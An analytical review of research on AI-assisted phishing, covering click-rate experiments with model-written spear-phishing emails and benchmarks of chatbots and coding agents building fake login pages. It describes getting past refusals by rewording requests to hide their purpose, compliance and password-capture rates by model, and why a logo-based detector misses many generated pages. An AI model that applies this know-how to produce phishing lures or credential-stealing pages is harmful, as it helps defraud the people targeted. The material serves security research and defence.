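In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent tailored emails to 101 volunteers and counted the clicks.

Each volunteer gave a university affiliation and a field of work when signing up. For two of the four groups, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for the person, usually read two to five sources and wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the email from that profile. One of these groups received the emails unedited. For the other, two of the researchers first checked the profile and the email and could change either.

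| Email | People | Clicked | Click rate (per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control) | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Automated | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| Automated, with human checks | 25 | 14 | 56% |

(The researchers state the count for the expert group. The other counts follow from their percentages.)

The researchers conclude that the automated emails performed on par with the experts'. With groups this small, they can say only that they found no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the automated emails runs from about 35% to 71%, and the true gap between the model's emails and the experts' could be as much as 27 percentage points in either direction.

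A formatting mistake makes the tie even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 copies of the expert email, the link covered the rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The researchers point out that this difference could easily be chance. But if the oversized link did attract clicks, then without the mistake the experts' email would have done worse than the model's.

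The experts wrote one email for the whole group, offering research posts across many disciplines so that it would suit everyone. Heiding and colleagues call this email semi-personalised and the model's emails hyper-personalised, because the model's could mention a person's own projects, interests or collaborators. The increase from 12% to 54% doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the control email made a less attractive offer, a workshop that people would have had to pay for.

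In each of the two automated groups, about 40% of the participants who gave their reasons said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, whose address the researchers had to invent.

The profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. These figures probably overstate how well the software performs, because the volunteers had already supplied their affiliation and field, which made even people with common names easy to find. The researchers also graded the profiles themselves.

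Human checking took an average of two minutes and 41 seconds per email and made no detectable difference to the click rate. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the checked group, but three-quarters of those edits changed only a word or two. They corrected the profile in 8% of cases.

### Four kinds of email at a German university

Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker outside the university who has only a list of staff email addresses. Their software searched the web for each address and took the text of the first five results. Openly downloadable models then picked out the information about the person, wrote a profile, chose a suitable invented sender and composed the email. The models were small versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Phi, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and all ran on a single graphics processor. The researchers read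 every email before it was sent and removed four.

Only the 4,010 employees with public information could receive tailored emails. After drawing 100 of them for emails written by hand, the researchers sorted the other 3,910 into three nearly equal groups by profile length. For comparison, 600 people, 200 from each group, received generic emails. Half of these 600 got GPT-4o's survey invitation and half got the human-written password-reset notice.

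A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 emails by hand, with up to five minutes per person to read web pages and two to write. The researcher had to use the same invented senders as the software.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate (per email delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
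| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

The 10.4% appears as 10.0% in the paper, which divides that one figure by emails sent.

The human-written emails did much better than the models' emails. They went to a random selection of the people with public information, and the senders were the same, so this is a fair comparison of writers, except that one person wrote all the human emails. With 99 emails delivered, the rate for that person's emails could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, and even 17% is well above the models' 10.4%.

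The university's filters were set to let all these emails through. In a separate check, the researchers ran 3,949 emails through the filters, which flagged one.

### Where the factor of 2.74 comes from

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by models "almost triples the click rate", with a factor of 2.74. Their appendix contains everything needed to check that figure.

The figure is the click rate for all tailored emails divided by the rate for all generic ones. Recipients clicked on 354 of the 3,276 tailored emails delivered (10.8%) and on 144 of the 3,653 generic ones (3.9%). But the 354 clicks include 24 on emails that a person wrote, and without those the factor for the models falls to 2.6.

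A bigger problem is that the two sets of emails went to different people. Every tailored email went to someone with public information online, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. The 600 people the researchers set aside allow a comparison between similar groups.

| Email | People with public information | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | none sent |
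| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, written by people | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

People with public information clicked more often than people without it, even when the email was generic. This may be because more of the accounts without public information were dormant. About 17% of the generic emails to those accounts never arrived, compared with 9% for people with public information, and some of the emails that did arrive may have gone to abandoned mailboxes.

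Among people with public information about them, the models' tailored emails got 1.5 times the click rate of GPT-4o's generic email, 2.1 times that of the human-written one, and 1.8 times that of the two generic emails combined. These click rates are based on emails delivered. The paper's own rates are based on emails sent. They are 10.0% for the tailored emails and, among the 600 people, 6.0% for GPT-4o's generic email and 4.7% for the human-written one, which makes the factors 1.7 and 2.1.

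The smaller factor is quite uncertain because it depends on only 18 clicks in the GPT-4o group and 14 in the other. A standard test of the difference between the tailored emails and GPT-4o's generic one gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Comparing the tailored emails with both generic emails together gives a p-value of about 0.001 and a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.5 for the factor. So tailoring, or something that went with it, very likely increased clicks, but a true tripling looks unlikely.

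The tailored and generic emails also differed in theme, which mattered far more than the writer in the lateral phishing experiment. To isolate the effect of tailoring, Czybik and colleagues would have needed a fifth email, a conference invitation in the same style but without personal details. Without that email, even 1.5 may overstate the effect of tailoring, or understate it if conferences are a dull subject.

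### More information, fewer clicks

In the German experiment, the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click, even though the model had more information for tailoring their emails.

| Length of profile | Tailored by models | Either generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

(Shares of emails delivered. The last column combines the two generic emails, with only 10 to 12 clicks in each row.)

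Tailoring more than doubled the click rate among people with short profiles and made almost no difference among those with long ones.

Czybik and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' text. They measured how many of the source material's words were kept in the profile, how much of the profile was kept in the email, and whether the email stayed on the same topics. When a model had only a few facts, it tended to repeat them, and the email stayed close to the facts about the person. When it had many, it paraphrased, dropped details and drifted off topic. The researchers conclude that emails to people with long profiles were less concrete and so less convincing.

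This explanation is plausible, but some of the measured differences are small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one, and it is hard to explain a halved click rate with so small a difference. The gap was wider at the earlier step from source material to profile, so if the explanation is right, most of the drop in clicks probably came from that step.

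The researchers also considered whether people with a large public presence are more careful in general. People with long profiles clicked on the generic emails about as often as people with short ones, which gives little support to that explanation, but there were too few clicks to settle it. Another possibility is that people with long profiles include many well-known academics, who have learned to ignore the dubious conference invitations they often get. Nobody has tested this, but it would reduce clicks on the tailored emails without affecting clicks on an internal survey.

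The researchers sorted people by the length of the profile that a model wrote, which is an imperfect measure of how much public information exists about them. They noticed that the models sometimes blended people with similar names, which probably made those profiles longer.

### Details that fit

The survey by Francia and colleagues shows more directly how detail can help or backfire. The 180 participants entered their workplace, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote each of them emails at four levels of detail.

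| What the model received | Mean convincingness (0–100) | Chose "open the link" |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, the odds that a participant would choose the link rose by 28% with each level, but only the fourth level clearly differed from the first. Mentioning a coworker may account for much of that difference. Participants chose the link for 47.3% of emails in which another named person mentioned the coworker, compared with 31.0% of emails from a department or organisation. But all 300 emails that mentioned a coworker were at the fourth level, so the survey can't separate the effect of the coworker's name from that of the other details that came with it.

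These are stated intentions from people who knew they were looking at phishing. Even so, the gain is modest given how favourable the conditions were. The participants supplied the facts themselves, so the model didn't have to find them or guess which of two people with the same name was the right one. An outsider would often struggle to learn who works with whom, and on what.

Participants also explained why they found their highest-rated emails convincing and their lowest-rated ones unconvincing. They mentioned personal relevance 329 times, and a third of those mentions were complaints. One person who got an email about lesson plans wrote, "I don't do lesson plans". Another pointed out that the team in the email didn't exist. Participants mentioned the channel 62 times, nearly always as a problem, because they would have expected a phone call or a Microsoft Teams message. A model can learn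 what somebody does from a job title on a web page, but it can learn little from that about how the person's office shares documents.

This fits the results from the German university. Each extra detail can make the email more convincing, but it may also be wrong, and a long profile that a small model compiled from five web pages probably contains more mistakes than a short one.

More detail also made people less likely to report an email. When people did not choose the link, they chose to report the email 37% of the time at the first level and 28% at the fourth, while deletion rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave the same way at work, a security team would receive fewer reports of tailored emails, even from employees who recognized them as phishing.

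### Why models tied with experts once and lost once

In Heiding and colleagues' American experiment, the human experts wrote one email for a whole group, while the researcher in the German experiment wrote to each person separately. Only the German experiment compares a model with a person when both tailored their emails, and the person did much better. The American result is better described as a tie between a model that tailored its emails and experts who mostly didn't.

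The models differed as well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest available in 2024, while the German experiment used small local models, partly because of the university's privacy requirements. In a small trial with people who had consented, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, expects more powerful models to get higher click rates.

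The 24.2% for emails written by hand is what one person achieved in seven minutes per email. A better model, or the same person given an hour for each, might well do better, so Czybik and colleagues have no good reason to treat the figure as an upper bound on what better models could achieve.

The search was also easier for the American software, which had each volunteer's field and affiliation and could keep searching until it had enough information. The German software started with an address and used the first five results.

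The recipients also differed: the American experiment used volunteers who expected marketing emails, and the other used employees who had just had a warning. This could explain why click rates were so much higher in the American experiment, but it can't by itself explain why the model caught up with the experts.

The three emails might have had similar click rates because many volunteers never saw them. According to the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues, only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up, meaning that they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. If most of the others never looked at their email, 54% to 56% is close to the highest click rate that any email could have reached, so emails of quite different quality could have had similar results.

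The groups, of 24 and 26 people, could also have been too small to reveal a real difference. In the German experiment, the person outperformed the models by about 14 percentage points, a 2.3-fold lead. A 14-point gap could easily go unnoticed in groups this small, but a 2.3-fold lead would have been much harder to miss.

The German experiment is the better guide to how small local models compare with a skilled person. The American one shows that stronger models could write tailored emails that people often clicked on, but it doesn't show whether an expert who tailored every email would have done better.

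### Three cents an email

The strongest argument for automated tailoring is that it is fast and cheap. Czybik and colleagues processed all 4,010 people in about 50 hours on one graphics processor, or 45 seconds per email, compared with seven minutes by hand. They estimate that renting such a processor would cost about $100 and web searches $20, or three cents per email.

The paper's introduction gives a different total of $150 for 3,310 people, or about four and a half cents each, and Czybik and colleagues kept that total in the version published in August 2026. The itemised total of $120 for 4,010 people matches the figure of three cents each, but it leaves out the cost of building the software and setting up the senders' web addresses.

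Automated tailoring costs so little that even a modest gain is worth having. Among people with public information, the tailored emails got between 3.6 and 5.4 more clicks per 100 delivered than the generic ones, so each extra click cost between 55 and 84 cents. The researcher who wrote by hand spent 29 minutes per click, worth about $17 at the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their estimates. On this evidence, a fraudster who needs one particular finance director would still do better to write by hand, but one who will settle for anybody in the organisation could send the 3,310 automated emails and expect about 330 clicks.

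Heiding and colleagues paid a similar price, about four cents per email. When two of them did the same research and writing by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. They estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They assume that a successful attack brings in $136 and, lacking data on crime, use marketing data for the share of clicks that lead to a payment. At the typical marketing rate of 2.35%, an attacker would earn about $66 an hour more than in an average American job with the automated emails, and $31 an hour less with the experts' emails.

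Most of that gap comes from assuming that the experts spend 30 minutes on each recipient, although in the experiment they wrote a single email for 24 people. If those 30 minutes cover all 24, the experts earn about $48 an hour more than the average job pays, not far behind the model. Heiding and colleagues are right that one email won't suit a large and varied audience, and automation would have a real advantage there. But an attacker targeting a fairly uniform group, such as the students of one university, might do nearly as well with one good email and no profiles.

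Automation also has a high upfront cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that developing their software took 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. They calculate that, for an attacker who could otherwise earn the world's average wage, the investment pays off after about 2,800 targets if many clicks lead to money, and after about 46,000 if few do.

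## Can models build fake login pages that look right and work?

Some models can build fake login pages that nearly always capture a password, but even their best pages look only moderately like the originals. In the largest test, which appeared in October 2026, about nine in ten of GPT-4.1's usable pages worked from end to end. For ten of the other 13 models, fewer than half did. The researchers measured only resemblance and function, so nobody yet knows how many people would type a password into one of these pages.

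### Chatbots in 2023

Researchers were asking chatbots for fake login pages within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, *Generating Phishing Attacks using ChatGPT* described how an attacker could get a site's source code from ChatGPT alone. That September, in *Exploring the Dark Side of AI*, ChatGPT wrote a program that copied a real site, along with a warning that this might be illegal. The code sometimes contained errors, which ChatGPT could usually correct on request.

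Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023), in *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, compared four commercial systems: ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4, Claude, and Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini. The study, which later appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, covered eight kinds of page: an ordinary fake login page and seven that added something to mislead visitors or detection software, such as a QR code leading to the fake page or a false browser window drawn inside it.

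The chatbots refused direct requests for phishing, so three computer science students wrote requests that didn't state the purpose. On average they needed eight or nine requests to get the design of a page right and between one and nine more for each added feature. Bard required the most. All four systems eventually produced all eight kinds. The students needed similar numbers of requests even though they knew different amounts about security. But all three could program, so the result is weak evidence about complete beginners.

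The chatbots could also write more requests like these. The three students scored 80 of the resulting pages from each chatbot, ten of each kind. They rated appearance from 1 ("hardly resembles") to 5 ("almost indistinguishable"). About half of GPT-4's pages averaged above 4, compared with roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's and Claude's. Four-fifths of Bard's scored around 2.8 or lower.

A page passed the function test if it contained everything the request asked for. GPT-4's pages passed in 72 of 80 cases, ChatGPT's in 65, Claude's in 64 and Bard's in 41. Ji and colleagues point out that a page could pass even if its parts didn't work together.

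Saha Roy and colleagues tested emails less directly. They had GPT-4 write a prompt to reproduce each of 2,109 real phishing emails, gave those prompts to all four systems, and used software to compare the results with the originals. GPT-4 scored highest on all four measures, two of which count how much wording a text shares with the original. On those two, a more persuasive rewrite would score lower than a word-for-word copy, so the scores don't measure whether anyone would believe the emails.

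They also checked whether security software treats model-made pages differently. They put 160 of the best ones online in harmless form, along with 160 human-made pages, and reported them all to public lists of phishing sites. For up to a week they checked every hour how many of about 80 security tools flagged each page. The two sets did not differ significantly. (The students had built 20 of the human-made pages themselves, because real examples of that kind seldom reach the lists.)

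As a defence, the team trained a small language model to recognise requests for phishing pages. Its accuracy was 94% on single requests and 96% when it could also read the conversation up to that point. The improvement would make sense if each request looks harmless by itself.

### The design of *PhishGen*

Ji and colleagues gave the same task to 14 models in three groups. The first group has four models they call commercial, including Llama 4, which is openly downloadable but which they used through an online service. The second has six small downloadable models that accept images, and the third has four uncensored models that accept only text. The target brands were Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo.

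The requests used seven combinations of material. Three contained only text, with one naming the brand, one describing what the page should do, and one describing how it should look. Three more paired each of these texts with a screenshot of the real page. The seventh gave the brand name and the real page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display.

Each combination came in 74 wordings. The researchers got most of these by having six other models rewrite a basic request in 12 ways. The paper presents the rewriting partly as a means of getting past safeguards, but most of the 12 ways are ordinary changes of wording, such as swapping synonyms or reordering a sentence. A model that accepts images therefore got 518 requests per brand. An uncensored model got 296, plus another 296 that included the word "phishing".

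The researchers could throw away a bad page and ask again, but they never edited the code by hand. They assumed an attacker with little programming experience.

| Model | Answered | Page names the brand | Similarity (1–5) | Stores the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 94% | 3.05 | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 81% | 2.36 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 97% | 2.94 | 71% |
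| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 10% | 2.20 | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99% | 94% | 2.67 | 50% |
| Pixtral | 100% | 95% | 1.78 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 92% | 2.00 | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 93% | 1.62 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Small | 99% | 86% | 1.65 | 17% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 91% | 75% | 1.29 | 4% |
| Daredevil (uncensored) | 100% | 94% | 1.88 | 29% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo (uncensored) | 99.6% | 82% | 1.70 | 24% |
| OpenVoid (uncensored) | 100% | 87% | 1.57 | 15% |
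| Dolphin (uncensored) | 100% | 78% | 1.53 | 9% |

"Answered" is a share of requests, and the other two percentages are shares of usable pages. The figures combine the four brands and leave out the requests that mentioned phishing. The paper's "GPT 5" is a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1.

### What 96.8% compliance means

Ji and colleagues report a "safeguard bypass" rate of 96.8%, which is the share of requests that got an answer. The name is misleading because only 4,736 of the 30,192 requests contained the word "phishing", and all of those went to uncensored models. The other 25,456 asked for a website that looked like a well-known one, which a design student or web developer might also request. The rate mostly measures how often models will build a lookalike login page when asked, and is weak evidence of how the commercial models would respond to an open request for a phishing page or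 email.

Four models accounted for most of the refusals. Of the 975 unanswered requests, 390 were to GPT-5.1, 230 to Llama 3.2, 196 to Phi and 97 to GPT-4.1. Seven of the other ten models left ten or fewer requests unanswered.

The models refused more often when the brand was financial. Among requests that didn't mention phishing, 6.3% for Wells Fargo and 4.4% for PayPal went unanswered, compared with 2.7% for Amazon and 1.8% for Facebook. The pattern was clearest in GPT-5.1, which refused 24% of the Wells Fargo requests and 12% of the Facebook ones. The researchers worry that uneven protection could push attackers towards less protected brands.

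The compliance rate also counts GPT-5.1's plain login pages as answers. The model answered 81% of requests, but only 161 of its 1,682 usable pages carried the brand's name. At most 8% of requests to GPT-5.1 therefore produced a page that both named the brand and stored a password, compared with at least 80% for GPT-4.1.

A lack of skill probably doesn't explain why a model asked for a fake PayPal page would return a plain login form, because GPT-5 made some of the closest copies when Malloy and Tegawende tested it as a coding agent. They used an earlier version in a different set-up, so the comparison is loose. Still, returning a plain form amounts to refusing the harmful part of the request.

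### How the pages look

A page counted as usable if it wasn't blank or visibly broken, so resemblance was tested separately. The 61 raters, hired through the online platform Prolific, saw each fake page next to the real one. The paper describes their average rating of 2.02 as moderately similar, but on the survey's scale a 2 meant "slightly similar" and a 3 "moderately similar". Only GPT-4.1 averaged above 3, and its Amazon pages scored highest, at 3.50.

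Commercial models scored 2.64 on average, well ahead of uncensored downloadable models (1.66) and other downloadable models (1.84). The difference between the two downloadable groups was not significant. Qwen3-VL, a downloadable model small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored higher than both GPT-5.1 and Llama 4. It also got the highest rating of any model on the Wells Fargo page, which was the hardest.

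The ratings average 2.21 for Amazon, 2.13 for PayPal, 2.00 for Facebook and 1.72 for Wells Fargo, whose login page is crowded with promotional material.

These averages are less precise than they look, and they come from an unusual mix of pages. Before the survey, the researchers had GPT-5 sort the pages into tiers by similarity and drew equally from each. If most of a model's pages fall into one tier, its average could be too high or too low. The main comparisons use ratings from 36 of the 61 participants, with 10 or 11 ratings for each combination of model and brand. Raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

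The gap between GPT-4.1 and the uncensored models is too wide for any of this to explain, but ranking models whose averages are a few tenths apart would be unwise.

Side-by-side comparison is also a stricter test than a victim would apply. Someone who follows a link from an email sees only the fake page, and might not remember PayPal's login page well enough to notice the wrong font. The survey's participants could look back and forth between the two pages. In 570 ratings, they mentioned style 464 times and layout 459 times, followed by a missing or broken logo. On the other hand, they had no reason to be suspicious and weren't risking their own accounts.

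These ratings are also hard to compare with the higher ones GPT-4 got in 2023. The students in that study used detailed descriptions of each point on the scale. When Ji and colleagues tried those descriptions on seven ordinary people, all seven ignored the technical wording and went by their overall impression, so the team replaced the descriptions with simpler labels.

### Names without logos

Models are much better at writing a brand's name than at drawing its logo. Software found the name in 84.4% of usable pages but the logo in only 18.2%. GPT-4.1 was again the exception, with a recognisable logo on 78% to 91% of its pages for the three brands other than Wells Fargo.

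The software probably can't recognise the Wells Fargo logo. It found no logo on any model's Wells Fargo pages, which Ji and colleagues take to mean that models imitate the bank without its logo. But it also found none on 19 real phishing kits for Wells Fargo, although kits usually contain the original image files. A separate program that works by recognising logos identified the bank on nine of those kits and on about a third of GPT-4.1's Wells Fargo pages. Excluding Wells Fargo, models reproduced the logo on 24% of their pages and kits on 60%.

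### Screenshots and HTML

| Material in the request | Answered | Usable, of those answered | Similarity (1–5) | Logo found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name only | 98.5% | 99.1% | 1.86 | 13.6% |
| Description of functions | 98.8% | 98.9% | 2.07 | 15.3% |
| Description of appearance | 99.2% | 98.6% | 1.93 | 16.3% |
| Brand name and HTML | 93.4% | 82.3% | 1.35 | 5.8% |
| Brand name and screenshot | 93.1% | 99.5% | 2.54 | 30.6% |
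| Functions and screenshot | 96.2% | 99.7% | 2.48 | 30.2% |
| Appearance and screenshot | 95.9% | 99.7% | 2.35 | 29.7% |

The rows with and without screenshots cover different models, which may explain why screenshots seem to make the pages more convincing and compliance slightly less frequent. The uncensored models can't take images, so they appear only in the first four rows, where they raise the compliance rate and lower the similarity.

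The published counts allow a fairer comparison among the ten models that accept images. These models answered 97% to 99% of text-only requests and 93% to 96% of requests with a screenshot, so adding a screenshot did reduce compliance, but by less than the table suggests. It also increased the share of pages that reproduced the logo, from 18% to 30%. The similarity ratings can't be broken down to these ten models, and some of the gap in those ratings probably comes from the mix of models.

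Surprisingly, the real page's HTML was the least useful material. The ten models answered only about 88% of the requests that included it, and across all 14 models nearly a fifth of the answers were blank or broken. Ji and colleagues suggest that the code triggers the models' safeguards. That could explain the refusals but not the broken pages, which may occur because small models handle long, complicated input poorly.

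### Whether they capture a password

The four commercial models produced little more than a quarter of the usable pages but half of the 10,889 that stored the test password. Of their usable pages, 70% stored it, compared with 24% for the uncensored downloadable models and 29% for the other downloadable models.

The 17,232 failures fall into eight classes.

| Failure | Pages |
|---|---|
| Server reports success but saves nothing | 7,061 |
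| Submitting the form has no effect | 4,028 |
| Visitor redirected without any data captured | 1,991 |
| Server program fails | 1,931 |
| No form on the page | 1,859 |
| Form sends data to the wrong place | 260 |
| Server rejects the test data | 96 |
| Page doesn't finish loading | 6 |

The largest class of failure accounts for a quarter of all usable pages, and an inspection like the one in 2023 could easily miss it. The method of testing matters less for a model as good as GPT-4.1, because only 61 of its 1,975 pages failed in this way.

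GPT-5.1 produced 347 of the redirects, far more than any other model, and they make up almost a third of its failures. These pages sent visitors to the real site without recording anything. The researchers think this may be a harmless habit that happens to prevent the theft, but they don't claim to know the cause. Together with the missing brand names, this pattern suggests that the model may avoid the harmful parts of the task, but nobody has tested that directly.

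The uncensored models' success rate rose from 20% to 29% when the request openly mentioned phishing, perhaps because the word made it clearer what the page had to do. Compliance was close to 100% either way.

Ji and colleagues conclude that removing refusals doesn't make a model good at phishing. Their results support this, but the uncensored models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers note that no strong uncensored models were consistently available. The ordinary downloadable models, most of similar size, did only slightly better. So the results show that small models are poor at this task. A large model without safeguards might match or beat GPT-4.1.

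A login page can be hard to copy but easy to make work. GPT-4.1's Wells Fargo pages had its lowest similarity rating but its highest success rate, with 450 of 478 working. All four brands need roughly the same program behind the login form, however crowded the page is.

The success rates include the pages that the researchers regenerated. They chose these pages based on appearance, so regenerating them probably improved how the pages looked more than how they worked. An attacker could also regenerate pages, and would need only one good one.

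Each attempt costs very little. A page from Gemini took 22 seconds and cost $0.002 on average, or about $0.003 per working page. GPT-5.1 was the most expensive, at 93 seconds and $0.71 per page. Because so many of its pages failed, each working one cost about $2.11. Among the uncensored models, Dolphin took six seconds per page and WhiteRabbitNeo took almost six minutes.

### Comparison with criminals' kits

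Criminals can already get a fake login page without a model by buying or copying a kit. Ji and colleagues searched 4,409 kits collected between July 2021 and March 2025 and found 64 that imitated one of the four brands in their study. They classed 37 of these (57.8%) as functional, compared with 38.7% of model-made pages overall. But GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini each did better than the kits.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the kits. Of the 27 counted as failures, only 14 failed outright. The researchers couldn't verify the other 13 because the address for the stolen data was still a placeholder, presumably left for the buyer to fill in. Without those 13, the kits' success rate is 73%, higher than Gemini's and not far below Llama 4's. The tests also differed, since the researchers checked whether a password entered on a model-made page reached a file on their own server, but for kits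 they checked where the data would go. With so few kits, only GPT-4.1 is clearly ahead of them, whether or not the 13 are included.

Kits are much more elaborate than anything the models wrote. Their HTML averaged 28,551 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while the models' averages ranged from 199 to 811. The extra code doesn't necessarily make the kits more convincing, and there is no direct evidence that it does, because the survey participants didn't rate them.

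A kit also covers only the brands its maker has prepared, whereas a model can attempt any site. That may be the main reason an attacker would choose a model to imitate a small employer's login page, though *PhishGen* tested only famous brands.

The contrast between kits and models may not last, because criminals can now get both from one platform. Maundrill (2026), in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*, reports on Athena StealthRoute, a phishing-as-a-service platform with a built-in "AI Studio". Customers of phishing-as-a-service pay for ready-made tools instead of setting up their own.

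### Why a detector missed most of the pages

Ji and colleagues also ran screenshots of the pages through Phishpedia, a detector that recognises a brand by its logo. It flagged 15.5% of the model-made pages and 53.1% of the kits.

Phishpedia missed most of the model-made pages because most had no recognisable logo. It flagged 67% of GPT-4.1's pages, a higher rate than for real phishing kits, and 48% of Gemini's. Those two models made 14% of the usable pages but over half of those it flagged. GPT-4.1 reproduced the logo on 84.6% of its fake Facebook pages, and Phishpedia flagged 87.5% of them. It flagged only 6% of GPT-5.1's pages.

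Many of the misses are therefore not very alarming. A plain login form with no name or logo doesn't imitate any brand, and a detector that flagged it would also flag many legitimate sites. The more worrying pages name the brand and look reasonably like the original but have no logo that the software can match. For example, Llama 4's PayPal pages had an average similarity rating of 2.45, and 69% of them named the brand, but Phishpedia flagged 2%.

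Phishpedia is also only one kind of defence. The security tools in the 2023 test, which could use reports of phishing sites, flagged model-made and human-made pages at similar rates.

The models' pages have weaknesses that a detector could use. On average, 73% of a model's pages for a given brand looked nearly the same, and for GPT-4.1's Amazon pages the figure was 98%. Software that could recognise one of these pages would have a good chance of recognising another. The models also tended to leave out the detailed settings for fonts and line spacing that real login forms have. The researchers recommend combining these signs with brand names and logos, but they haven't built such a detector and sampled only four genuine pages, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

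### Newer models

*PhishGen* came out in October 2026, but the models in it are considerably older. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, the Gemini model from June 2025, and GPT-5.1, the newest of the commercial models, from November 2025. The Gemini model was a preview of Flash-Lite, a small and cheap version, so its results are weak evidence of what Google's best model could do even at that time. None of the 14 models that built pages was a Claude model.

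The most common failures in *PhishGen* were coding mistakes, and coding is one of the areas where models have improved fastest, so newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes when they comply. But a newer model can also comply less fully, as GPT-5.1 did, so the share of requests that produce a working fake page could rise or fall.

Searches turned up no test of whether pages built by newer models store a password. In the closest study, by Malloy and Tegawende (February 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex and two Gemini 3 models, working as coding agents, every time produced a site that ran.

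## What can coding agents do with a screenshot of a real site?

Malloy and Tegawende tested coding agents from eight model families and found that the best ones could build a copy of a website from a screenshot, and that the copy ran on every attempt. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored well on how closely the copies resembled the original. The researchers did not type a password into the copies or show them to anyone.

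### Working in a loop

A chatbot writes a web page in a single attempt. Ji and colleagues ran the code exactly as their models returned it and gave the models no feedback on whether the pages worked.

A coding agent can test and revise its own work. It writes replies in a fixed format that other software interprets as commands, such as an instruction to create a file or start a program. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the agent as text. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again. In Malloy and Tegawende's tests, this happened in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, through the GitHub Copilot Chat extension.

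The loop should help most with code that crashes. It helps less when a server reports success but saves nothing, the most common failure in *PhishGen*, because there is no error message. The page's resemblance to the real site is also hard to correct this way. Malloy and Tegawende list functions that let an agent read text output, but they don't mention any agent comparing its finished page with the screenshot.

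They also had no comparison group of models doing the same task without tools, so the study can't show how much the loop adds. The loop may hinder some models. Most of Llama 4 Maverick's usable pages in *PhishGen* worked from end to end, but as an agent the same model never produced a site that ran. Malloy and Tegawende report that the Llama models mostly described how to write the code and made few requests to use their tools. The two studies set different tasks, but their results suggest that an agent needs to be good at using tools as well as at writing web pages.

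### One website, five requests

Each model received a screenshot of the same website and five differently worded requests to copy it. The requests gave a false, harmless-sounding reason for wanting the copy. The researchers took a screenshot of each copy that ran. A model's success rate is the percentage of the five requests that led to a screenshot, so it can only be a multiple of 20%.

| Model family | Models | Sites that ran | Similarity score, by model |
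|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 5 | 23 of 25 | 18–25% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 5 | 18 of 25 | 27–100% |
| Grok (xAI) | 5 | 18 of 25 | 0–25% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 5 | 17 of 25 | 17–23% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | 5 of 25 | 31% (one model) |
| Mistral | 4 | 1 of 20 | 31% (one model) |
| Llama (Meta) | 5 | 0 of 25 | none |
| Nova (Amazon) | 3 | 0 of 15 | none |

The abstract mentions 40 agents and 200 code bases, but the published results cover 37 agents and 185 attempts, of which 82 (44%) ran. Nine models succeeded in all five attempts. With only five attempts each, a model with a perfect score could still have a true success rate of about 50%, and the gap between GPT-5 (80%) and GPT-5.2-Codex (100%) is one site.

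The GPT, Claude and Gemini models are built into Copilot, while the researchers reached the others through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The built-in models may have had an advantage because their makers or Microsoft had adapted them to these tools. But that can't fully explain the results, since the Grok models came through OpenRouter and did about as well as GPT and Claude.

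Many of the failed sites needed only small changes, which the researchers didn't make because they wanted to imitate a user who can't program. (They did tell a model to create files when it typed its code into the chat.) A fraudster with some programming experience might get a fair amount of use out of a model that scored zero in this test.

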